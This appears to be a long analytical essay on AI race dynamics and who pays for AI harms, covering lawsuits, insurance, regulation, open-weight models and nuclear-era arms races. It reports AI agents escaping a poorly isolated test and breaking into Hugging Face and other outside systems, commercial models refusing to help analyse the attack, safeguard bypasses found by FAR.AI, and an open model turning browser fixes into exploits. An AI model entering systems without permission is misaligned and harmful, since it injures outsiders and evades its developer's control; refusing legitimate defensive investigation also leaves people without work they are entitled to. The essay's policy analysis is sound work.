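In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking ability with some safety restrictions removed, and about 700 of them took part. Hugging Face was not involved in the test, so the break-in was an externality in the strict sense.

Hugging Face had to run its own investigation of the attack. Jacobs (2026), in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*, reports that commercial AI tools refused to analyse the code involved because they could not distinguish an investigation from an attack, so the company used a freely available model on its own computers to review more than 17,000 actions.

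Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, did not sue. He publicly asked OpenAI for complete records of what the agents had done and for $100 million in computing power for developers and researchers to build better defences. OpenAI had not publicly agreed to either request when Jacobs wrote. The $100 million was not an estimate of Hugging Face's losses, and much of the benefit would have gone to others. Delangue regarded the attack as a problem for the whole field rather than one company's failure.

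The decision not to sue matters because liability changes a company's behaviour only if the company has to pay damages. Hugging Face also had a business reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, which distributes its open-weight models through the site. A victim may accept a favour from the company instead of suing, even with a strong case.

Other victims had less bargaining power. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, lists attacks by OpenAI's agents on RubyGems, a service that distributes free software, and on Australian government websites. OpenAI apologised to Australia, but Australian taxpayers will pay for the checks and repairs unless OpenAI does. Anthropic's models broke into three outside organisations during badly configured tests, as the Anadolu Agency reported in July. The victim of a break-in has to find out what the intruder accessed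 and replace anything it can no longer trust, even if the intruder meant no harm and took nothing of value.

OpenAI did suffer some losses, mainly from pausing training. Those losses may have made the company more careful, but they did not compensate anyone. OpenAI also faced political pressure. Axios reported in September that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face breach. An inquiry takes up executives' time and can lead to new laws, but it cannot award damages.

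### What the courts can reach

On 29 September, a New York non-profit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco. ABC News' *AI safety group sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports LASST's claim that the agents stole credentials and reached parts of the systems that run Hugging Face's service. According to Constantin, CNBC thought this was the first public case seeking to hold an AI developer liable for harm by its rogue systems. If so, nobody had publicly asked a court to hold OpenAI responsible in the eleven weeks between the attack and this lawsuit.

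LASST wants the court to forbid OpenAI and its agents from entering computer systems without permission, and it is not asking for money. It brought the case under California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows private parties to obtain court orders and restitution but not damages. Hugging Face is not a party, and LASST bases its right to sue on the staff time and money it diverted to deal with the hack. If LASST won, OpenAI could be held in contempt of court for a future break-in, but such break-ins are already illegal. OpenAI says the case is completely without merit.

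In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also sued OpenAI, alleging that it misled and endangered the public, according to BBC's *OpenAI sued by California over Hugging Face attack* (2026). A state has more money and legal power than a small non-profit, and it can act when the victim would rather not.

It should be fairly easy to prove who caused the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI ran the agents itself and published an account of what they did. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, also bars companies from arguing in their defense that their AI caused the harm autonomously. Some security researchers blamed a badly isolated test environment rather than a new kind of danger. If they are right, the case against OpenAI may be stronger, because courts have long dealt with companies that fail to secure dangerous equipment.

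Causation is much harder to prove when a user commits the harmful act. In December 2025, the estate of Suzanne Adams, a Connecticut woman whose son had killed her, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced his delusions about her. A court must consider what he would have done without the chatbot. AB 316 doesn't settle that question, because a company can still argue that it could not have foreseen the harm or that someone else was responsible. The estate knows which chatbot he used, but the victim of an anonymous fraudster may never learn whether AI was involved.

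Courts can nevertheless make an AI company pay outsiders a great deal. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 per book, to settle a case about books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The downloaded files showed whose work it had taken. American copyright law also sets minimum damages of $750 for each eligible work, so authors did not have to prove how many sales they had lost. A legislature could set fixed damages for other harms, such as a payment for every computer system an AI agent enters without permission.

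Such a payment would not work if the company's share of the damage exceeded what it owns. If the right share were one fifth, the $132 billion that Anthropic held in June 2026 would cover its part of a disaster costing up to $660 billion. Any damage beyond that would cost Anthropic little more because it could not pay, and a company that would go bankrupt either way has no financial reason to prefer the smaller disaster.

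The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed a partial solution in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When a company causes a small accident that could have been a catastrophe, courts would add punitive damages for the larger risk it took. If an incident did $10 million of damage but had a one in 1,000 chance of doing $100 billion, the expected cost of the catastrophe would be $100 million, so the company would pay $110 million in total. Making the company pay for the risk while it can still afford to would give it a reason to prevent catastrophes.

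The one-in-1,000 figure would be hard to establish. Each side would hire experts to estimate it, and nobody has enough experience of such accidents to show who is right. The US Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation, which would rule out most awards for a near miss that did little damage.

### What insurers will cover

Insurance could provide money for victims and give companies a reason to be careful, since insurers would charge careless companies more. But insurers need data to set prices. Swiss Re could judge Waymo's cars from claims over 25 million miles, while frontier models change every few months and their worst accidents have not happened yet.

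In November 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from policies they sell to businesses. AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions at that time. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. A business with such an exclusion has to pay for the damage itself, which gives it a reason to choose a more reliable model or demand that the developer protect it against losses. If the business cannot pay, the exclusion leaves the victim worse off.

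Other insurers have begun to cover AI failures. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian start-up, began selling insurance through Lloyd's of London for losses from AI tools that perform worse than expected. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company combines insurance for AI agents with safety standards and audits. Both mainly cover ordinary failures of the AI products that businesses use. These failures happen often enough for insurers to set a premium, and the losses are small enough for them to pay.

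The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of insurance for new AI risks, although one of the newspaper's sources said the figure was much lower. Even $300 million is only a fifth of what Anthropic agreed to pay over pirated books. Insurers can cover house fires because few houses burn at once, but they are wary of AI partly because one faulty model could cause thousands of claims on the same day. Choi and colleagues warn that many AI products rest on a few similar models, so a flaw in one could disrupt banks and hospitals at once.

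Since 1957, an American law called the Price-Anderson Act has governed who pays for nuclear accidents. The operator of each large reactor must now buy private insurance, and must also contribute to a shared fund if an accident at any plant costs more than the insurance covers. Together, the insurance and the fund provide roughly $16 billion. A similar fund for AI would give each company a financial interest in its rivals' safety as well as its own. But nuclear operators owe nothing beyond that total, so the public would still bear the cost of the very worst accidents.

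### What regulators can charge

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The American state laws carry much smaller penalties. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical incidents. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

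Anthropic's revenue averaged about $183 million a day in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, the European limit of 3 percent of a year's turnover would be about $2 billion, or 11 days' revenue, while California's $1 million is about eight minutes' revenue. The European limit would be lower for a company growing this fast, because it depends on the previous year's turnover.

By the previous section's estimate, a six-week delay could cost a company up to about $2.7 billion in revenue. If that is right, the company might lose less by paying the maximum European fine than by waiting six weeks to comply. Lost revenue overstates lost profit, and a company could face several penalties, but California would need to find thousands of violations before its fines cost the company as much as the delay.

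The Commission can also order a developer to withdraw a model from the European market. Losing access to a market could cost far more than a fine, as it did for Cruise when California suspended its permits. But thousands of businesses may depend on a popular model, so a regulator would be more reluctant to order its withdrawal than to stop a few hundred robotaxis.

California's law mainly requires honesty from AI developers. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated frameworks for managing frontier risks in 2025. California can now penalize a developer for breaking its own framework, so a once voluntary promise is enforceable. But a company that follows its framework and still harms somebody has not violated that part of the law. A company can also reduce its legal risk by promising less, as long as its framework covers what the law requires. Incident reports can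 help California and New York discover dangers earlier, but the two states do not make companies pay for the damage itself.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the controls work, hire an independent auditor or evaluator, and set up an independent board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties, and doesn't require companies to publish the audits. It leaves open the possibility of making these steps law later.

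The accord may still be useful. An auditor could find a poorly isolated test environment before agents escape from it, and a director who ignored a written warning would be easier to blame afterwards. But the accord sets no financial penalty for breaking it, and complying with it doesn't increase what a company owes victims.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan uses his model of three racing companies to estimate how much the accord could achieve. He assumes that audits lead every company to raise the share of computing power it uses for safety from 5 to 25 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to about 54 percent, but the companies also put more into capability research because greater safety makes speed less dangerous. With the same share for safety and a common rule on speed, the chance would be about 4 percent. These figures depend on the same assumed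 scenario as his other results, and the model does not cover whether the audits would work. But they illustrate why the accord would leave the race in place, since it does not reduce what a company gains by going faster.

### Which harms already come back to the company

Harm from frontier models clearly falls on outsiders, so the answer to the fourth question is yes. The answer to the fifth question, whether anyone makes the developer pay, depends on who is harmed.

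Paying customers have the most power over an AI developer when its product is faulty. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave him wrong information about a discount, rejecting the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A business that has to pay for such mistakes will look for a better supplier. Its contract may limit what it can recover from the developer, but losing the customer can cost the developer much more than a refund. Developers therefore already bear much of the cost of unreliable output, as long as customers notice it.

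When a user uses a model to harm a stranger, the developer may lose nothing and even earn a fee from the user. Bengio and colleagues report that people misuse AI for scams and blackmail, but that there is limited systematic data on how often this happens and how much harm it does. Without such data, an insurer can't set a premium and a regulator can't tell which company's safeguards are worst. A developer may act out of shame after a notorious case, but that does little for victims whose cases never reach the news.

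When a company loses control of its own agents, whether it can be made to pay for the harm depends on how much damage they do. After a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, the victim knows whom to sue, the company has records of what happened, and the damage is small compared with the company's revenue. Courts could make the company pay if victims were willing to sue. After a much larger accident, the company would run out of assets long before it had paid for the damage. Companies therefore have the weakest financial reason to prevent the accidents that would do the most harm, and regulators would have to act before those accidents happened.

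## Open-weight models: fast imitation and harm that cannot be recalled

A company that publishes an open-weight model gives up the power to shut it down, which OpenAI still had over the agents that broke into Hugging Face. Anyone can download the weights, the billions of numbers a model learns in training, and run or change the model on their own computers. Cheap copies make being first less valuable, which weakens the case that race dynamics apply. But the publisher can no longer watch how people use the model or take it back. This strengthens the case that externalities apply, because outsiders are more exposed to harm and less likely to be compensated for it.

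### How far behind the open models are

Since January 2026, the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's capability index. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles about every four months, the best open models can complete tasks roughly half as long as the best closed ones can. Epoch AI's list of findings, *Open-weight models*, gives a lag of about three months in October 2025, so open developers have roughly kept pace but have not caught up.

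In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared the hacking ability of two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with that of older closed models. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier. AISI also ran both in a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than a model seven months older that was not among the best at hacking even when new, so its lag on long attacks is probably more than seven months.

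AISI had found gaps of six to ten months for most of 2025, so its results suggest that open models were catching up. But in October 2026 Epoch AI put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on its own index of hacking ability. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI models, suggests that a popular general index also makes open models look closer to the frontier than they are.

### How knowledge spreads

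Open developers keep up while using far less computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax combined. Open developers can keep up partly because followers can learn from leaders.

Some of this learning comes from publications. Academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons through a problem before answering, several companies built their own versions within months. OpenAI had explained little about how o1 worked, but just knowing that such a model was possible helped the other companies.

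Researchers also take knowledge with them when they change jobs, but this helps the leaders too, because they can pay more. Epoch AI reports that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek. The leaders can also read whatever the open developers publish, so neither job changes nor publication obviously favours the followers.

Followers probably gain most by training on a leading model's outputs, a practice called distillation. Epoch AI guesses that this can reduce the computing power a follower needs several-fold, but less than tenfold. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI, the maker of the Kimi models, of collecting about 16 million exchanges with Claude through more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied that it trained its latest model, Kimi K3, on such data.

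Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, explains why copied answers may prepare a model poorly for long tasks. If a copy has a chance ε of straying from the original's path at each step, its chance of straying at least once in *T* steps is 1 − (1 − ε)^*T*. With ε at 1 percent, that is about 10 percent over 10 steps and 63 percent over 100. The copy was trained only on the original's successful path, so it hasn't learned how to return to it. This would fit AISI's finding that GLM-5.2 was further behind on the 32-step attack than on short tasks, though AISI could not tell why the models stalled.

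Leaders can slow imitation by hiding a model's reasoning or by offering their best models only to selected customers. Followers can also stop publishing their weights. Meta was once the best-known advocate of open weights but kept its 2026 flagship, Muse Spark, closed.

### What investors thought of two Chinese models

In January 2025, DeepSeek's R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and science. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million tokens (short pieces of text) that the model produced, while OpenAI charged $60 for an early version of o1. Kimi K3, which Moonshot launched on 16 July 2026, came close to the best American models but was not cheap, at $15 per million output tokens. Running a standard set of tests on it still cost 29 percent less than on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

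Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, measured how market prices changed over a few days around each release. He used 15 to 17 July for Kimi K3 and 24 to 27 January for R1, because investors reacted to R1 only after several days.

| Change in price | DeepSeek R1 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 index | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 index | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| OpenAI (futures) | no data | −5.0% |
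| Anthropic (futures) | no data | −1.8% |
| MiniMax | no data | −17.1% |
| Z.ai (listed as Zhipu AI) | no data | −35.1% |

The American indices fell by almost the same amount both times, but different companies lost the most. In Taboga's interpretation, R1 made investors think that AI would need fewer chips, while Kimi K3 only added another supplier of good models at the going price. That was worst for companies that sold similar models and little else. Shares in Alibaba and Tencent, which also develop open models but have many other businesses, hardly moved.

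These are raw price changes, and Taboga does not claim that the releases caused them. Companies were reporting earnings in both periods, and in July a wider fall in chip shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran also affected prices. His table has no January 2025 prices for MiniMax or Z.ai, so it can't show whether R1 would have hurt their shares as much. The July figures are also weak evidence about the effect of open weights, because Moonshot had only promised to publish Kimi K3's weights at the end of the month and nobody could download them yet.

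### What imitation does to the prize

Leading developers lost market share to open models without losing sales. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many models, the share of text handled by closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 64 percent in January 2025 to 23 percent in July 2026, but the amount they handled grew almost fortyfold. OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily, so the fall in share is probably smaller elsewhere.

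The competition is also recent. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claims that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming tasks that made Anthropic rich. Interconnects argues that closed models stay ahead by making new, more valuable tasks possible, while open models make older tasks cheap.

If so, imitation shortens the time a company profits from each advance but does not end the race. A leader can charge a premium for a new ability for perhaps four months, and then it needs another. Open models therefore move the answer to the first question, whether being first brings a lasting gain, closer to no. But a company still has a reason to hurry its next model when the price of its last one is about to fall.

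A few days after Kimi K3 came out, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which overtook it. Nobody can train a frontier model in a few days, so Kimi K3 can at most have brought the launch forward. Some commentators suspect that American companies keep finished models in reserve for such moments, but Taboga found no public evidence of this.

Closed developers have also released open models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss and Google's Gemma, and they sell things that nobody can download, including computing capacity, support and contracts. Within days of launching Kimi K3, Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscribers because it didn't have enough computing capacity to serve them all.

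### If every company published everything

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* examines the extreme case of imitation, in which every company immediately publishes each discovery about capabilities. Gan's model predicts that the companies would then all slow to the pace they would have chosen together, without any rule requiring it.

The contest disappears first, because all the companies work from the same knowledge and reach each level at the same time. Extra research therefore gives none of them a better chance of winning the prize.

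The hazard externality disappears too. With shared knowledge, extra research by one of three companies moves everyone forward a third as far as if all three had done it. It saves a third as much time and adds a third as much danger, so the company faces the same trade-off as the whole industry.

The algebra is short. Let *z* be the average share of computing power that the *N* companies spend on research into capabilities. Each company's payoff is

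e^(−*H*(*z*)) × e^(−*rT*(*z*)) × (*B* + Π/*N*),

where *H* is the total hazard, *T* the time until arrival, *r* the monthly discount rate, *B* what a surviving company is worth without the prize, and Π the prize. The last bracket doesn't depend on research. The industry's total payoff is *N* times the whole expression, so whatever *z* is best for one company is best for all of them. In Gan's main scenario, this share would fall from 50 percent to 0.33 percent if only the contest disappeared, and to 0.06 percent with full publication, the same as under a common rule.

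Gan names three ways real releases fall short of this ideal. First, a delay before publication gives the publisher a head start. With his fitted value, a company four months ahead of two equally advanced rivals wins the prize 40 percent of the time instead of 33, so companies still have some reason to race. Second, a company that keeps some research private has a reason to speed up again. Third, foreign rivals can read the discoveries without publishing their own, which the model does not account for.

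Today's open-weight models are even further from the ideal, because a company can publish weights without explaining how it trained them, and the leading companies don't publish their best weights. The theoretical model also leaves out the expense of research and includes only its effect on the common pace. A real company might leave the expensive work to others, which could make progress slower than even the companies would want.

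The danger in Gan's model is that developers lose control of AI. He does not count the harm that people might do with downloaded copies, so full publication could make the externality worse even if it ended the race.

### What the publisher can no longer do

A company that runs a model on its own servers can look for misuse, ban users, fix weak safeguards and withdraw the model. AISI points out that the company permanently loses these abilities once it publishes the weights. It can train the model to refuse dangerous requests before release, but people who have the weights can often undo that training easily.

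After the release of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, researchers discovered that it could produce sexual images of children. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* reports that the model still circulates widely, even though its official host eventually took it down.

Some open models will help with dangerous tasks with little or no tampering. The non-profit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 hacking tasks and biology tasks with possible uses in weapons, and the model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. Another non-profit, FAR.AI, found hundreds of general ways around the safeguards of two closed models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but xAI and Google can fix their models for every user at once.

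In an example from Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six versions of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. The code for such a fix can become public before users receive the update. Anyone still waiting for it would have been vulnerable, whether or not they had ever used AI.

### Who tests before release

Unlike a closed developer, which can continue its safety work after launch, an open developer has to finish before it publishes. Safety work therefore delays an open developer's release more, and a rival might get ahead in that time.

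OpenAI postponed the release of gpt-oss in the summer of 2025 to run more safety tests. Sam Altman explained that weights can't be pulled back once they are out. OpenAI also trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, to see what a malicious user might achieve, and published the results. But OpenAI made its money from closed models, so its business could withstand the delay.

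DeepSeek published far less about V3.2 in December 2025. Transformer found no mention of pre-release safety tests in the document describing the model, though DeepSeek may have run some without reporting them. The following summer, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 without a safety framework and, according to The Next Web, did not answer a reporter's questions about it. Outsiders have done more of the testing since. Besides AISI and SaferAI, the US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, assessed GLM-5.2 and judged it probably the most capable open model at hacking when it came out, though well below the strongest closed American models. These tests are useful warnings, but they can't prevent the release of weights that are already public.

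Z.ai has close rivals, but nobody has shown that competition is the reason. Chinese AI rules focus on political content and social stability, and a developer with no rivals might also skip tests that nobody requires.

Untested open models could still make other companies less careful. As Transformer describes, an American company may see little harm in releasing a dangerous model if others will exist anyway. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework already allows such a response to a careless rival. That reasoning is weak while the best open models are months behind, because a new closed model can do dangerous things that no open model can yet.

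### What openness is good for

Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 after commercial tools refused to analyse an attack on the company. A model that refuses nothing is useful to defenders as well as attackers. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues that systems that stop one attack can help stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because hospitals can't change their methods in a week as ransomware gangs can.

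Open weights also let outsiders check a model without the developer's permission. AISI uses them for safety research that it could not do through a company's website. A hospital can run an open model without sending patients' records to anyone, and the developer can't alter or discontinue the hospital's copy.

Openness spreads economic power too. If a few companies controlled every good model, they could decide who used AI and at what price. Mozilla's technology chief told Axios (*AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, 2026) that cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less. Taboga cites an estimate that businesses could save about $25 billion a year by using open models more. Countries that can't build a frontier model benefit as well. Open models repeatedly catch up, a pattern that Späth's *The Great AI Game* (2026) calls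 the "great equalizer", at least for now.

The publisher collects very little of this benefit, so it should pay for very little of the harm under Choi and colleagues' rule that a company's share of the harm should match its share of the benefit. That rule is a poor reason to excuse the publisher, because their model assumes that a company can withdraw an unsafe product before it does more damage, and published weights cannot be recalled.

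### Who answers for a modified copy

Suppose one person removes a model's safeguards, another posts the modified model online, and a third uses it to break into a hospital's computer systems. The attacker is clearly at fault, but both the attacker and the person who removed the safeguards may be anonymous or unable to pay damages. The original developer is easier to find, but it will argue that strangers changed its product and then used it to commit a crime. The hospital can reply that the developer should have expected this, because everyone in the industry knows how easily safeguards can be removed.

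The case is simpler when a business runs an open model for its own customers, because they can sue the business as they would over any other faulty service. But the business may have nobody to recover the damages from, since, as Taboga notes, a file downloaded from the internet comes with no promise to cover losses.

The law partly settles who is responsible when someone modifies a model. California's AB 316 prevents companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from blaming its autonomy for harm, but it doesn't divide liability among them. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the AI Act, a company that modifies a general-purpose model generally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the computing power that trained the original, which is far more than removing safeguards takes. Under the European Union's new product liability rules, which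 cover products sold from December 2026, anyone who substantially modifies a product and then supplies it counts as its manufacturer. The rules exempt free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so courts may have to decide whether a company that gives away weights to attract paying customers is acting commercially.

Even a clear rule would not help the hospital much if the developer is abroad and has no assets within the court's reach. It may be more practical to act before publication, while the developer still has control. A regulator could require tests on a version without safeguards, as OpenAI did voluntarily, or a waiting period in which outsiders test the model on the developer's servers before anyone can download it. Moonshot planned a period of about two weeks for Kimi K3, but AISI intended to start its tests only once the weights were out. The White House's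 voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models reportedly doesn't cover open ones. If Washington required a waiting period, the rule would bind American companies, but Americans could still download whatever a Chinese company published.

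## Races between states: the atomic bomb, the missile gap, and the United States and China

The US government can make an American company test a model before publishing it, but it cannot make a Chinese company do so. Rival governments also lack this power over each other, and each has to guess what the other is building. The United States guessed wrong in two famous twentieth-century arms races.

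### A race against a German bomb

German chemists discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938. The following August, Albert Einstein signed a letter, written largely by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that the discovery could lead to extremely powerful bombs. Many of the scientists who later worked on the American bomb had fled Europe. They knew that very good physicists had stayed in Germany, and feared that Germany was ahead.

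Germany and the United States made their main decisions about the bomb in 1942, and the United States began its full-scale effort just as Germany dropped out of the race. Early that year, the German army concluded that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war, and handed most of the research to civilians. In June, Werner Heisenberg briefed the armaments minister, Albert Speer, who provided enough money for work on a reactor but far too little for a bomb. That month, Roosevelt approved the full-scale programme that became the Manhattan Project, which cost about $2 billion and employed more than 100,000 people at its peak.

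The Americans learned this more than two years later. The Alsos mission, a team of soldiers and scientists who followed the Allied armies looking for German nuclear research, reached Strasbourg in November 1944. Papers they found there showed that the Germans had not even achieved a chain reaction, which an American team had achieved in Chicago in 1942.

The news did not slow the work. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Los Alamos laboratory when he heard that Germany had given up its bomb project, but hardly anyone followed him. The laboratory's director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, later said that his staff had never worked harder than after Germany surrendered in May 1945. They tested a bomb ten weeks later. By then the government had other reasons to want one. It was still at war with Japan, it had spent a great deal of money on the project, and some officials expected the bomb to give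 the United States leverage over the Soviet Union. Better intelligence about a rival can show that a race is unnecessary, but it may come too late to stop a programme that has taken on other purposes.

The test also harmed outsiders. Fallout landed on people in New Mexico whom the army had not warned, and Congress did not include them in its compensation scheme for radiation victims until 2025. Secrecy and haste both contributed to the harm, though a government with no rival might have been just as careless.

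### The missile gap

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on a rocket that could also carry a nuclear warhead to America. The next year, US intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. The estimate described what Soviet factories could build if the missiles had top priority, because US intelligence could not see what the factories were building. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on a promise to close this "missile gap".

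American spy satellites began to return photographs in August 1960. By September 1961, US intelligence had cut its estimate of Soviet intercontinental missile launchers to between 10 and 25. The true number was probably about four, and the missile gap was in the United States' favor.

The United States kept building anyway, and by 1967 it had 1,054 land-based intercontinental missiles and 656 on submarines. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary for most of that time, said that year that the country would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. He also thought the American build-up had led the Soviet Union to expand its own forces. When the two countries agreed to limit their missiles in 1972, the Soviet Union had about 1,600 land-based ones, including those under construction. It now had the lead that Americans had wrongly believed it had in 1960, and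 the American build-up may have contributed to that lead.

### When the rival was real

Other Soviet programmes were as serious as Americans feared, or more so. Stalin turned a small atomic project into a crash programme two weeks after Hiroshima. American intelligence thought the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was 1953, but the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949, with help from spies at Los Alamos. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, the philosopher Toby Ord argues from this spying that rivals would learn the key ideas for a powerful AI and stay close behind, even if security were as tight as at Los Alamos. Developers would then have little time for safety research just before they build the AI, so he argues that they cannot leave it until then.

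American restraint might not have prevented a Soviet hydrogen bomb either. Soviet physicists were working on one before President Truman announced in January 1950 that the United States would develop its own. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, later wrote that Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness.

The Soviet biological weapons programme is the most troubling case. President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969, and both countries signed a treaty banning such weapons in 1972. The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its own programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. Americans suspected some cheating but did not know its scale. They could count missile silos by satellite, but the treaty had no inspections, and the biological work needed only laboratories and fermenters that could have passed for civilian ones.

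The race to the Moon shows how a one-sided race can become mutual. Kennedy set the goal of a landing in 1961, but the Soviet government did not formally commit to one until 1964. After the Americans won in 1969, Soviet officials claimed that they had never been competing, and many people in the West believed them. The Soviet Union kept its giant Moon rocket, which had failed in all four launches, secret from the public until 1989. A government's public silence about a goal is therefore weak evidence that it doesn't have that goal.

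### Technologies that states left alone

States do not pursue every technology that might give them an edge. If they did, some would presumably have tried to clone their best scientists. Grace lists about ten kinds of technology that countries have developed far more slowly than they could have, for reasons of safety or ethics, including nuclear energy, fracking, genetically modified food, geoengineering and human cloning. A notable case, in her view, is the genetic modification of humans. She argues that it would make countries more competitive, yet hardly any pursue it, even though they never explicitly agreed not to. China imprisoned one of its own scientists, He Jiankui, for editing the genes of twin girls born in 2018.

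Whether this counts as restraint depends on what the countries gave up. Grace only guesses at the economic value of these technologies, and for cloning and gene editing it looks small. Dolly the sheep was the only success in 277 attempts. A clone of a scientist would take more than 20 years to grow up and might choose another career. Thousands of genes each have a slight effect on traits such as intelligence, so nobody knows how to edit an embryo to produce a more intelligent adult. Any government that tried would face the scandal immediately, and any benefit would come under a later government.

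Restraint was less consistent across countries when the gains were larger and came sooner. France banned fracking, while the United States used it to become the world's largest oil producer. Germany closed its last nuclear power stations in 2023, while China was building more than any other country. European governments prevented most genetically modified crops from being grown, but farmers in the Americas planted them widely. In each case, some countries held back even though others did not, which counts against the idea that competition forces everyone to follow. But each technology still went ahead somewhere, and that would be enough to cause harm with a technology that could endanger the whole world.

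Grace's list therefore doesn't show that every state would give up a technology that promised a large and rapid advantage. This objection doesn't affect her point that nobody has a reason to build a sufficiently dangerous AI, but that point depends on states judging the danger accurately. Restraint can also keep incentives weak. If scientists can't experiment on human embryos that will become children, nobody learns how valuable those experiments might have been.

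### The case for winning

Today's race, if there is one, is for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people can, and for superintelligence, which would do it far better than people. The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025 under the title "Winning the Race", claims that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. It compares the contest to the space race and treats regulation mainly as an obstacle to winning.

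*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) explains more fully why a state might feel it has to compete. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. Their argument starts from the fact that no authority stands above states, so each has to protect itself. If AI can do the work of people, a country's economic power will depend on how many advanced chips it has. AI might also locate submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make missile defence reliable, which would leave a rival unable to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A superintelligent system would be more valuable than any one weapon because it could speed up the invention of new weapons of every kind. A country that had sole control of it might achieve a "strategic monopoly", with every other state at its mercy.

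Others argue that a lead would make the world safer. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that a country comfortably ahead could use part of its lead for safety work at the most dangerous moment. The model in "Racing to the Precipice" also predicts this for a leader with a wide margin. But Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that his plan requires China to do nothing while the United States builds a decisive weapon. It also requires an American government that wants to use its lead for safety, and they see little sign of one.

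In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and his co-authors say they think a monopoly on superintelligence could be decisive but is too dangerous for any country to pursue. They expect that any state that tried would provoke its rivals to sabotage the project, with cyberattacks or even strikes on data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and want states to preserve it as a deterrent.

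### How long a national lead would last

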